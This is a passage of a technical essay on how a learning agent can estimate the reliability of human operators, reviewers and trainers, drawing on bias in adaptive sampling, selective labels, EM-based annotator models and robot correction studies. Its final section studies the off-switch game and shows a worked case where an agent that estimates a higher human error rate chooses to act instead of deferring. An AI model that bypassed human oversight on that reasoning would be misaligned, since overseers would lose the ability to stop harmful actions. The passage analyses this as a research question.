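If the operator instead succeeds only 40% of the time, the same prior leads the agent to overrate them, but the agent keeps asking and so keeps seeing failures. It drops the operator after three requests on average, losing about 0.6 of a success. The agent soon corrects this error but may never correct its error about the better operator, even though both operators differ from the controller by 20 percentage points.

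Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. It arises when a learner repeats what has worked and sees results only for what it tries. They found that this biases the learner against risky and novel alternatives. Among operators, the bias would count against people whose results vary a lot and newcomers still learning the job.

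Learning more slowly reduces the bias, but Denrell and March point out that it also makes the learner persist longer with poor options. A Beta(8, 4) prior, which has the same mean as Beta(2, 1) but four times the weight, cuts the share of agents that abandon the 80% operator from 32% to 11%. It also raises the number of requests needed to drop the 40% operator from about three to six.

The bias can appear even if the agent doesn't stop asking altogether. Assuming independent results with a constant mean, Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the final average is too low, on average, whenever a better start leads to more trials later. Suppose the agent gives an 80% operator two tasks, then ten more if both succeed and only one more otherwise. The operator's observed success rate will average 0.736, because ten new results dilute a good start but only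 one dilutes a bad start.

Bayesian updating only partly solves the problem. If operators are drawn from the agent's prior, its estimates are right on average across operators. But Denrell also showed that when the prior and the results follow normal distributions, and a higher early estimate leads to more trials, most final estimates fall below the prior mean and a minority of high estimates offsets them.

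More initial trials do not guarantee a good outcome either. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied a series of decision-makers who each choose between two options after seeing all earlier results. Each option has a constant success rate, and results for one give no information about the other. If everyone picks what looks best so far, there is a real chance that nearly all will choose the worse option, even when they start with many trials of each. This also holds for Bayesian decision-makers whose beliefs are beta distributions. A small share of optimists greatly reduces the losses, because everyone else sees their results. In a fleet of robots with a shared log, it might therefore be enough to give a few robots an optimism bonus.

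People make the same error about each other. On his web page *Hot Stove Effect*, Denrell cites research in which people underestimated how trustworthy others were because they avoided those they distrusted and so never learned otherwise. He adds that social life can break this pattern by exposing people to things they would have avoided. A supervisor would have a similar effect by sometimes overruling the agent and assigning a task to an operator it has neglected.

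### When observed rates are too low and when they are too high

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, under two conditions, each operator's observed rate averages no more than the true rate, and averages less if the number of trials depends on the operator's results. The first condition, "Exploit", means that if the agent would choose an operator with a given average, it would also choose that operator with a higher average, all else being equal. The second, "Independence of Irrelevant Options", means that if the agent doesn't choose an operator, that operator's past results do not affect which of the others it chooses. With only two options, Exploit is enough.

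One of their examples has three trials, which here are tasks given to operators A and B, who succeed 90% and 50% of the time. Each operator gets one task, and the third goes to whoever did better, or to A if they tie. A's observed success rate averages 87.8% and B's 48.8%, so both are underestimated, and A, the better operator, is underestimated by more. The bias is far worse in the earlier case of the 80% operator and the agent that never explores. Across many such agents, the operator's observed rate settles at an average of about 60%, no better than the controller's.

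The result applies to an operator and a number of rounds fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, called the earlier work misleading for practitioners because real analyses often break this restriction. They give a formula for the bias in one operator's observed rate, which also holds if the results determine when data collection ends:

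bias = −Cov(observed rate, number of trials) / expected number of trials.

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when operators with higher observed rates tend to have more trials. In the example with two initial tasks, the covariance is 0.56 and the expected number of trials is 8.76, so the bias is −0.064.

The rule for when to stop testing can reverse the sign of the bias. Suppose operator B's true success rate is 0.5, and a supervisor tests B until the first success and then closes the record. High observed rates then come from records with few trials, and the observed rate averages 0.69. Shin and colleagues proved that the bias is never negative if better results can only make testing end sooner and nothing else depends on the results.

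Choosing an operator because of a good record also makes the observed success rate too high. If ten operators all succeed 70% of the time and each does 20 tasks, the best record among them averages 85%, but the operator who achieved it should still be expected to succeed on only 70% of the next 20 tasks. When agents combine all three practices, the net bias can be in either direction. In general, the true success rate is likely to be higher than the logged rate for an operator the agent dropped early, and lower for one chosen for an excellent record.

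Adding up the successes and trials from many separate records removes the bias in the example with two initial tasks and gives the correct rate of 0.8, because short, unlucky records then carry little weight. But this works only if the operators are equally skilled, which is the assumption behind complete pooling.

### Sending the operator only hard tasks

Even a long record can mislead if the agent asks for help only with certain tasks. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent does the easy ones itself and hands over the hard ones:

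| Task | Operator's true rate | Controller's true rate | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | Controller |
| Hard | 60% | 30% | Operator |

The operator's observed success rate is 60% and the controller's is 80%, so an agent that compares the two will conclude that the controller is better, although the operator is better at both kinds of task. If the agent then gives every task to the controller, successes per hundred tasks fall from 70 to 55. Giving every task to the operator would instead raise the expected number to 77.5.

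With the request and failure costs used earlier, asking for help is worthwhile only if the operator beats the controller by at least 20 percentage points. The operator's lead is 15 points on easy tasks and 30 on hard ones, so the controller should do the easy tasks and the operator the hard ones. This was the original division of work, and the agent would be abandoning it because of data collected under that division.

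In Simpson's paradox, the agent can correct the comparison by looking at easy and hard tasks separately. Here it has no results for the operator on easy tasks, so reweighting the log cannot supply the missing 95%. If the agent records difficulty, it can at least detect that those results are missing.

### Outcomes that only some decisions reveal

Sometimes the operator's decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a reviewer approves a command, its effects show whether it was safe, but if the reviewer refuses it, nobody may ever find out. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) gives the example of calls to a child maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if a worker decides to follow up the call.

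Suppose that two reviewers, E and F, each receive 100 proposals, of which 10 are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Dangerous proposals refused | Safe proposals refused | Harm among approved proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 5 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 95 (5.3%) |
| F | 8 of 10 | 32 of 90 | 2 of 60 (3.3%) |

E makes the right decision 95% of the time and F only 66%. But the agent cannot check the refused proposals, so it can observe only the number each reviewer refused and the figures in the last column, where F looks better. An agent that measured reliability by that column would favour reviewers who refuse nearly everything.

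Selective labels can also distort the agent's estimate of its own controller. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system that sends some of a language model's cases to human experts and receives the correct label only for those cases, after the expert has finished. If such a system sends mainly the cases that are difficult for the model, an estimate based on those labels will understate the model's overall accuracy.

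### Separating skill from caution in radiologists

Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) faced this problem in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, which uses 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Once a patient with suspected pneumonia has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the diagnosis was right. But a missed case can show up later, so they counted a miss when a patient who had not been diagnosed with pneumonia returned and was diagnosed with it within 10 days.

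Like the remote assistants who looked for school buses, radiologists can differ both in skill and in the threshold at which they call a case positive. Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more cases. If the radiologists had differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer, so they must differ in skill.

The researchers could compare radiologists because patients reached them almost at random, depending on who was working. Each radiologist should therefore have had about the same share of patients with pneumonia. Suppose one diagnoses pneumonia in 90 of 1,000 patients and misses 5 cases, while another diagnoses it in 120 of 1,000 and misses 15. The second radiologist must have found 10 fewer real cases but made 30 more diagnoses, which means 40 more false alarms. The second radiologist is therefore less skilled,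 whatever threshold each uses. The calculation does not require knowing how many patients had pneumonia.

The same method can help compare E and F if the proposals they reviewed are random samples from the same source. F let through 3 fewer dangerous proposals and refused 35 more in total, so 32 of the extra refusals must have been unnecessary. F's decisions are therefore preferable only if a missed danger is more than about 11 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. These counts don't show which reviewer is more skilled, because F might just be more cautious.

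In the hospital data, the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia ranged from 8.9% to 12.3% between the 10th and 90th percentiles of radiologists. The share sent home with undiagnosed pneumonia ranged from 0.2% to 1.8%. Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist receives a noisy signal of the patient's condition and diagnoses pneumonia if the signal is strong enough. The signal's correlation with the true condition averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes.

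On average, radiologists behaved as though missing a case were 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. When misses are this much worse, it makes sense for a radiologist with a less reliable signal to diagnose more patients. Forcing everyone to diagnose at the same rate could therefore make outcomes worse. For the same reason, a system that pushed all its reviewers towards one approval rate could worsen the decisions of those with good reason to be cautious.

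These conclusions depend on patients being assigned to radiologists nearly at random. Patients of radiologists who diagnosed often differed slightly from patients of those who diagnosed rarely. The differences were negligible in a subset of hospitals chosen for balanced patient ages, and the main results still held there. The measure of misses is less reliable because it leaves out patients who recovered by themselves or went to a hospital outside the system, and it may include some who caught pneumonia after the first visit. Other doctors also contribute to diagnosis and treatment, so some of the apparent variation in radiologists' skill may come from them. Comparing misses and diagnoses can rank only some pairs of radiologists, and the precise figures for skill depend on the fitted model.

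Better labels would reduce the need for these assumptions. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) uses medical decisions that doctors had to make before test results arrived. The results later showed the truth for both treated and untreated patients, so the researchers did not need random assignment to deal with missing outcomes. Where no such test exists, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that differences between decision-makers can still give a range for the unknown quantity. An exact figure requires the stronger assumption that all decision-makers make the same use of information missing from the data.

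### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is for the agent to ask at random occasionally, whatever its current estimate. Suppose the agent that gave up after one failure still hands over an average of one task in 20 at random. A single success then raises its estimate back to 0.6, and it starts asking normally again. If the operator is in fact worse than the controller, with a success rate of 40%, the random requests lose one success per hundred tasks and interrupt the operator five times. That loss is small compared with the 20 successes per hundred that the agent loses when it wrongly stops asking a good operator.

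Random requests also produce data that the agent's earlier estimates could not have influenced. Nie and colleagues used held-out data for this purpose and developed a statistical correction for data already collected. The correction accounts for the choices that produced the data, and it reduced both bias and error in their experiments. The agent still cannot use it to estimate how an operator would perform on a kind of task the operator has never done.

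If the agent asks more often about some tasks than others, it can weight each result by one divided by the probability of asking. Suppose there are 400 easy and 400 hard tasks, and the agent hands over every hard task and a random 10% of the easy ones. The operator succeeds on 38 of 40 easy tasks and 240 of 400 hard ones, an observed rate of 0.63. Each easy result stands for ten tasks, so the weighted rate is

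(10 × 38 + 240) / (10 × 40 + 400) = 0.775,

which is the operator's true average across all 800 tasks. The price is a noisier estimate when the probabilities are small. If the agent asked about only 1% of easy tasks, four results would stand for 400 tasks, and one failure among them would lower the estimate by 12.5 percentage points. If the probability is zero, the method fails completely.

The weighted average describes a typical task, but to decide who should do the next task, the agent needs a rate for tasks of similar difficulty. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* shows a way to measure difficulty without using the operator's own results. The researchers classed 20 cases as basic or complex by how often a control group of physicians had diagnosed them correctly. An agent could similarly use other operators' results, or the controller's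 confidence before the handover. Adjusting for difficulty requires no interruptions, but it can't correct for anything the measure leaves out.

Random requests are unsuitable when one failure could injure someone. A safer option is to give operators tasks with known answers, such as recorded scenes or simulated faults. In *Can clinicians identify community-acquired pneumonia on ultralow-dose CT?*, ten clinicians assessed the same 128 scans, and the researchers compared their answers with a radiologist's. Individual clinicians recognised 62% to 94% of the pneumonia cases and correctly ruled out pneumonia in 30% to 89% of the others. Since everyone saw the same scans and every scan had a reference answer, neither selection by difficulty nor missing outcomes can explain these differences.

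Such tests take time, in this case 1,280 readings. The reference answer can also be wrong, and people may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. If test tasks are easier than real ones, the agent will overrate its operators in the situations where it cannot safely experiment. When the operator only gives advice, another safe option is to ask for an answer but let the controller act as usual. This takes the operator's time and shows whether the advice was right, if the correct answer later becomes known.

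Each remedy needs records that an ordinary log of successes and failures leaves out:

| Remedy | What to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | Which requests were random | To analyse them separately from requests the agent chose |
| Weighting | The probability of asking, for every task | A later version of the software may not be able to reconstruct it |
| Adjusting for difficulty | Difficulty before the decision, including for tasks the agent kept | To reveal kinds of task the operator never receives |
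| Assigning requests to operators at random | Who was available, who got the request and what they decided | To check that operators received similar tasks |
| Known-answer tasks | The reference answer, its source and who has already seen the task | To correct bad references and avoid testing memory |

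## Judging feedback and corrections when the right action is unknown

An operator who tells a robot that an action was wrong, or steers its arm somewhere else, usually leaves no record of the right action. Tasks with known answers provide that record, but someone has to prepare them, and for many skills nobody can say in advance which of several movements is best. The agent can still estimate how reliable its operators are by comparing their feedback and corrections with those of other operators and with what it has learned from reward.

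### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on medical records, where observers can make errors and nobody knows a patient's true answer. Their method estimates each observer's error rates anyway, by alternating between two steps:

1. Use the current error rates to work out how probable each possible answer to each question is.
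2. Use those probabilities to recount how often each person was right.

This is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as "slow but sure". Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a software tool for combining crowd workers' answers, still uses the same two steps.

Suppose that three reviewers, G, H and J, each judge the same 100 robot actions as right or wrong. To keep the example small, assume that right and wrong actions are equally common and that each reviewer is equally accurate on both. (The full method estimates separate error rates for each true answer.) The first guess is that the majority is always right, which gives accuracies of 0.88 for G, 0.86 for H and 0.70 for J. The last column shows the first step of the calculation:

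| Who disagrees with the other two | Actions | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 44 | 0.99 |
| J | 30 | 0.95 |
| H | 14 | 0.74 |
| G | 12 | 0.66 |

The majority is least reliable when G disagrees with it, because G has the best record. In the second step, each time the other two outvote G, G gets credit for 0.34 of a correct answer and the other two get 0.66 each. The new accuracies are 0.86, 0.84 and 0.63. After many more rounds, the accuracies settle at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60.

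A little algebra shows where these figures come from. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are g and h, and their errors are independent, the rate r at which they agree satisfies

2r − 1 = (2g − 1)(2h − 1).

G and H agree on 74 actions, G and J on 58, and H and J on 56, so the left-hand sides are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2g − 1)² = 0.64, so g = 0.9. Two reviewers would give only one equation for two unknowns, so the method needs at least three reviewers or some other source of evidence.

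On yes-or-no judgments, three reviewers with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would agree with each other exactly as often as three with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The data cannot show whether the reviewers are mostly right or mostly wrong, so the method has to assume that people are better than chance on average.

The formula also relies on errors being independent once the true answer is fixed, which can fail simply because tasks vary in difficulty. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, and everyone is right 95% of the time on the easy ones and 55% on the hard ones, each person's true accuracy is 75%. But their errors cluster on the hard questions, so they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent, and the formula overestimates each person's accuracy at 82%.

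The estimates can also be sensitive to small changes in the data. If H and J had agreed on 54 actions instead of 56, G's estimated accuracy would have been 0.99. J is not much better than chance, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero. More questions, more reviewers, or a prior learned from earlier reviewers, as in partial pooling, would help.

### Weighing votes about an action

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a reviewer is an operator who watches the agent and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". Researchers often call this person a trainer. Many early systems turned the labels into rewards, such as +1 and −1, but the right size for such a reward is hard to choose. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, treated each label as evidence about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, assumes that a label is correct with probability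 C. If Δ is the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is good is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

With C = 0.8 and two net votes in favour, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. If the trainer were really right only 60% of the time, the correct probability would be 0.69. At C = 0.5 the probability is always 0.5, so the agent ignores the trainer.

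Advise multiplies the probabilities from feedback by those the agent has learned from reward. Suppose there are two actions, only one of which is best, and experience so far gives the left one a 0.3 probability of being best. Two net votes for left raise this to 0.87.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer whose C the algorithm knew. They measured the gain over learning without feedback as a share of the maximum possible gain. With a perfect trainer who labelled every action, Advise gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best of three rival methods gained 0.58 and 0.16. With a trainer who labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise did worse in Pac-Man than a rival that used labels to bias the choice of action (0.13 against 0.25), but better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09).

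Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 volunteers, who labelled actions in recorded games. The agent assumed that C was 0.7. The table shows its average score over 1,000 games of learning:

| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers | 462 | 413 |
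| Volunteers, told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |

The simulated trainer did no better than people, although the researchers had expected it to. Its feedback was based on only one winning strategy, so it marked moves from other winning strategies as wrong, whereas people could approve of several. The last row shows that the same people gave less useful feedback under different instructions, so C depends on the situation as well as the person.

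Cederborg and colleagues also point out that someone who misjudges an action once is likely to misjudge it again. With C = 0.8, five "right" labels for one action give a probability of 0.999 that the action is right. If all five come from one person and reflect the same belief, the probability should stay close to 0.8.

With several trainers, the agent can add up their votes after weighting each by the trainer's log-odds of being right, ln(C/(1 − C)). A trainer who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If one 90% trainer disagrees with five 60% trainers, the one outweighs the five by 2.20 to 2.03. The probability that the better trainer is right is only 0.54, and the decision would go the other way if the five were each right 61% of the time. Reviewer G similarly outweighs H and J combined, so the weighted vote always follows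 G. It is right 90% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a majority vote.

### Estimating reliability while the agent learns

Advise needs to know C in advance. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, removed this requirement by applying the EM algorithm during training. Suppose a trainer has labelled an action "right" h⁺ times and "wrong" h⁻ times, and the agent currently gives probability P to its being the best action. The new estimate of C from this action is

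(P × h⁺ + (1 − P) × h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻).

With eight "right" labels, two "wrong" ones and P = 0.9, the estimate is 0.74. The agent then averages these estimates across the actions it encounters, giving more weight to actions that have more feedback and to those whose values are more certain.

The probability P comes partly from reward, so the method can check a trainer's feedback against the agent's own experience instead of other reviewers' judgments. It can therefore assess a trainer who works alone, which is impossible when reliability is measured by agreement between people. The method is weaker early in training, when feedback would be most useful, because the agent has little experience then.

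Yamagata and colleagues tested the method in Pac-Man with eight simulated trainers, who were right between 20% and 90% of the time and labelled a fifth of the actions. The estimates for all eight converged to the true values, and the agent learned faster than one that assumed every trainer was right 80% of the time (C = 0.8). In tests with one trainer at a time, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to do the opposite of what the less accurate trainer advised.

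*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) addresses tasks where reward is too rare to check trainers against. Its system relies on agreement between trainers and assumes that more than half of them are better than chance. A trainer's trust score is (α + 1)/(α + β + 2), the mean of a beta distribution with a Beta(1, 1) prior, where α and β count the times the trainer agreed and disagreed with the trainers' combined verdict. Confident verdicts count for more than doubtful ones. If the combined verdict gives "right" a probability of 0.9 and "wrong" 0.1, α rises by 0.8 for each trainer who agreed with it, and β rises by 0.8 for each who disagreed. The system starts with weighted voting and shifts towards Bayes' rule as its trust estimates become more certain.

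In one test, 50 simulated trainers each had a 10% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions. The combined method was the most accurate in nearly every setting. Simple voting did slightly better when all the trainers had the same accuracy, below 75%, because there were no differences between them to learn. In a second test, five simulated trainers taught an agent to cross a grid without falling off a cliff. With trainers who were right 70% of the time on average, the agent got about 90% of the way to the best solution, compared with about 70% for a single trainer. The system also asked again about doubtful verdicts. Asking about every action took roughly ten times as much feedback and produced worse policies at most levels of trainer accuracy.

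*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combines reliability estimates with a rule for choosing questions. After each episode, the agent requests feedback on the actions with the highest uncertainty, based on both reward and earlier feedback. The method keeps a probability distribution for each trainer's reliability instead of a single figure, which matters when a trainer has given few labels.

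They tested it on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent decides when to give insulin and how much. Four simulated trainers were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. The table shows the percentage of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range:

| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7 | 49.5 | 54.4 |
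| Adolescent | 45.7 | 69.6 | 75.6 |
| Adult | 60.6 | 80.4 | 88.6 |

Most of the gain came from having any feedback at all, and choosing the questions added 5 to 8 points. In a game with many routes to success, choosing them made almost no difference. In a separate Pac-Man test, agents that estimated the trainer's accuracy, C, did well whatever its true value, while those that assumed it was 0.8 did badly when this was wrong. When 0.8 was correct, assuming it worked slightly better than estimating it.

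These three studies used only simulated trainers, with constant accuracy and independent errors. They show that the methods work when their assumptions hold. People get tired, misread the situation in similar ways and change their standards, and none of the three studies simulated any of these behaviours.

### Demonstrations from people of unequal skill

An operator who demonstrates a task or takes over provides a movement for the agent to copy, rather than a label. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, gives everyone's movements equal weight. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) proposes ILEED, which estimates a policy and each person's expertise together. It requires a record of who gave each demonstration, but not of how skilled they are.

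ILEED describes each situation by the skills it requires and each person by how much of each skill they have. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results, and converts the sum into an expertise level ρ between 0 and 1. A person who scores 2 for steering and −1 for inserting parts has an expertise of 0.88 in a situation that requires only steering and 0.27 in one that requires only inserting. With a fixed set of possible actions, the person in the model follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random. If one of four actions is best, a person with ρ = 0.8 chooses it 85% of the time.

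The method estimates expertise much as Dawid and Skene's does. A better policy makes it easier to tell who is skilled, and knowing who is skilled improves the policy. Setting everyone's expertise to 1 reduces the method to behavioural cloning.

We cannot always work out both the best policy and each demonstrator's expertise from their choices in one situation. Suppose one demonstrator goes left 80% of the time and another 65%. The best policy might be always to go left, with expertise levels of 0.6 and 0.3, or it could equally be to go left 90% of the time, with levels of 0.75 and 0.375. Both explanations fit the choices perfectly. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the method can find the right policy if it already knows which skills each situation requires and if those requirements overlap enough, because each person's skills must then explain their behaviour in many situations at once.

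ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and up to 60%. The tests included simulated grid worlds, robot control data from people and human chess endgames. But the model treats all errors as random, so it cannot represent a demonstrator who consistently does the wrong thing. A successor, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), was tested on demonstrators who differed in accuracy as well as precision, using simulated control tasks and a mix of simulated and human play on Atari games.

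### Corrections from skilled and unskilled operators

Zhao and colleagues had a skilled and an unskilled operator each train a robot to push a T-shaped block into place. The skilled operator needed 99 steps per successful episode, and the unskilled one needed 125. Counting steps doesn't require knowing the right action, but a cautious operator would also take more steps.

Their method, SiLRI, fits a model to the human corrections that gives the average correction in each situation and how much corrections vary. The robot then minimises

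(−Q + λ × D) / (1 + λ),

where Q is the future reward it expects, D is the squared distance between its action and the average human one, and λ is a weight that depends on the situation. The weight rises when the robot strays further from the human average than the variation in corrections allows, and falls towards zero otherwise. At λ = 3 the distance from the human gets three quarters of the total weight, and at λ = 0 only reward counts.

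HG-DAgger, an older method, copies whatever operators do when they take over. Its results varied more between the two operators than SiLRI's did. HG-DAgger often led in the first ten minutes of training, when any human guidance was better than the robot's own attempts, but it fell behind as poor corrections accumulated. When the task was hanging a decorative knot, its success rate dropped to 40%, while SiLRI's reached 100% after an hour. On another task, Zhao and colleagues fixed the weight on imitation at 0.5, and the robot again learned quickly at first and then got worse.

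A second project shows how much harm treating all corrections alike can do. In *BEE*, Zhao and colleagues started with a robot that could plug in a phone charger 90% of the time. A method that stored human corrections without modelling their quality lowered the success rate to 58% with the same amount of data as the other methods, and needed about three times as much data to reach 97%, while *BEE* reached 100%.

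SiLRI fits one model to all operators' corrections and does not estimate how reliable each operator is. If one operator always passes an obstacle on the left and another always on the right, the average path runs into the obstacle and the variation is large. SiLRI would then sensibly rely on reward, but it could not distinguish two consistent operators from one erratic one. Recording which operator made each correction, as ILEED requires, would make it possible to tell these cases apart.

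### Errors in when people step in

The moment an operator takes over is also feedback, since it suggests that the robot has just done something wrong. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent this timing is. Two operators watched 100 videos of failed robot attempts five times each and marked when they would step in. For both, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 100 frames, or 3.3 seconds.

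Delays like these cause the wrong actions to be penalized. Some systems, including the one in *GAINS*, give the robot a penalty of 1 for the step just before a takeover. If the robot acts 30 times a second and the operator reacts one second late, the penalty applies to an action 30 steps after the mistake.

In *GAINS*, the robot learns the range of results that might follow each action, then chooses between actions by averaging only the worse part of each range. It does not estimate each operator's delay. Suppose one action leads to a result of 10 half the time and −1 the other half, while another always leads to 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but the average of its worst 70% is 2.1, so the robot picks the second. This makes the robot avoid actions that sometimes prompt a takeover, even if the timing varies.

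On a simulated box-arranging task, *GAINS* succeeded 94% of the time, 44 percentage points more than RLIF, which treats every takeover as an exact sign of failure. On two real robots, its success rate passed 90% within 35 to 60 minutes. In the simulations, people decided when to step in, but trained programs supplied the corrections. Zhang and colleagues had used *GAINS* to train those programs for the two hardest tasks, including box arranging, so its large lead there may not carry over to human corrections.

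Operators may also perform badly just after taking over. *ROVE* studies a humanoid robot whose operator wears a headset and controls its body and hands by moving their own. Even highly skilled operators hesitated at first, pulled the hands back or needed time to match the robot's posture. A robot trained with HG-DAgger copied this behaviour and was less successful than one trained only on demonstrations.

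*ROVE* divides each takeover into an adaptation period and a recovery period, and places a large penalty at the end of the adaptation. When it estimates the value of a situation, it gives more weight to good outcomes than bad ones, so one clumsy recovery doesn't give the situation a very low value. It then uses these values to label actions as better or worse than usual, whether a human or the robot performed them. Over three rounds of data collection, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

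The system's designers also tried placing the penalty at the moment of takeover, so that the hesitant period counted as part of the recovery. With other settings equal, success on the whiteboard task fell from 65% to 50%. With 20 trials per policy, that is only three fewer successes, which is weak evidence for the exact position of the boundary. HG-DAgger's poor results on both tasks are stronger evidence that the first moments of a takeover need separate treatment.

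### When agreement is misleading

Reviewers who make the same mistakes can appear reliable. Suppose that H and J learned their job from the same faulty manual and always give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time. G works independently and is right 90% of the time. H and J agree on every question, and each agrees with G on 66%. The agreement formula then gives H and J an accuracy of 100% and G an accuracy of 66%. Asking more questions would only increase the agent's confidence in these wrong estimates. Adding reviewers would help only if they had not used the manual.

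Known-answer tasks would reveal the mistake, since H and J would get about 30% of them wrong. Reward can also reveal it if following the manual makes the task fail. In that case, an agent that judges trainers partly by its own experience, as in Yamagata and colleagues' method, has an advantage over one that relies only on a panel.

Rare expertise can look like error for a similar reason. Suppose five people review 100 robot actions, 10 of which will slowly damage a motor. One reviewer is a specialist who judges all 100 correctly. The other four approve the 10 damaging actions and judge the other 90 correctly. An agent that infers accuracy from agreement will rate the four at 100% and the specialist at 90%, the reverse of their true accuracy. Estimating expertise separately for each situation does not help, because the four also agree in those 10 cases. When one person repeatedly disagrees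 on one kind of task, the agent could instead investigate before lowering their score.

If the simulated trainer had graded the Pac-Man volunteers, it would also have marked their approval of winning strategies other than its own as mistakes. Yet the agent learned more from the volunteers' feedback than from the simulated trainer's.

People can also disagree because they want different things. This is common in language model training, where the system learns a reward from people's choices between two answers. Suppose three people prefer short answers and two prefer detailed ones, and each follows their own preference 90% of the time. When they compare short answers with long ones, a model that assumes one answer is right fits their choices perfectly by giving the first three an accuracy of 0.9 and the other two an accuracy of 0.1. It then counts the other two's votes for the detailed answer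 as evidence for the short one. If all five vote according to their preferences, the short answer wins only three to two, but the model puts the odds that it is "right" at 9⁵, or about 59,000 to 1.

Reversing an unreliable trainer's votes helps when the trainer has mixed up two buttons, but when the trainer holds a minority preference, it counts their votes as support for the opposite of what they want. Erskine and colleagues cite Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), who instead model the distribution of people's preferences and look for hidden context behind the differences. Yamagata and colleagues add that low trainer scores may mean the reward function is wrong, in which case the designer should change the reward function rather than the trainers.

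Asking the same question twice, some time apart, helps separate noise from real disagreement. When choosing between two options, someone who follows their own preference 90% of the time will give the same answer twice in 82% of cases if their lapses are independent, while someone who answers at random will do so in 50%. But a person with a fixed misconception is just as consistent as one with an unusual preference. To tell them apart, the agent needs questions with factual answers, such as whether a quoted figure is correct. It can use the results to estimate the person's reliability on similar factual questions, but they are no reason to discount the person's preferences.

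## How doubts about the human affect an agent's willingness to defer

An agent that defers because humans are usually right has less reason to defer once it estimates that they are usually wrong. If the agent underestimates their reliability, it may bypass someone who would have stopped a harmful action.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this problem using a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is. It is considering one action, which has a value U to the human, and it has three options:

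- act at once without consulting the human, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0).

If the human knows U and never errs, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because the human allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, and waiting is worse if the human might err.

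The robot also gains nothing by waiting if the human's decision is unrelated to U, so it would have no reason to leave its off switch working.

### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or harmful. Compared with acting at once, deferring helps when the human blocks a harmful action and hurts when the human blocks a good one. Deferring is therefore better than acting when

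(1 − e) × expected harm avoided > e × expected benefit forgone.

Take an action that is worth +1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Deferring is worth 0.75(1 − e) − 0.25e, which simplifies to 0.75 − e:

| Error rate the agent uses | Value of deferring | Value of acting | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator A, 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Defer |
| Pooled, 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Act |
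| Operator B, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | Act |

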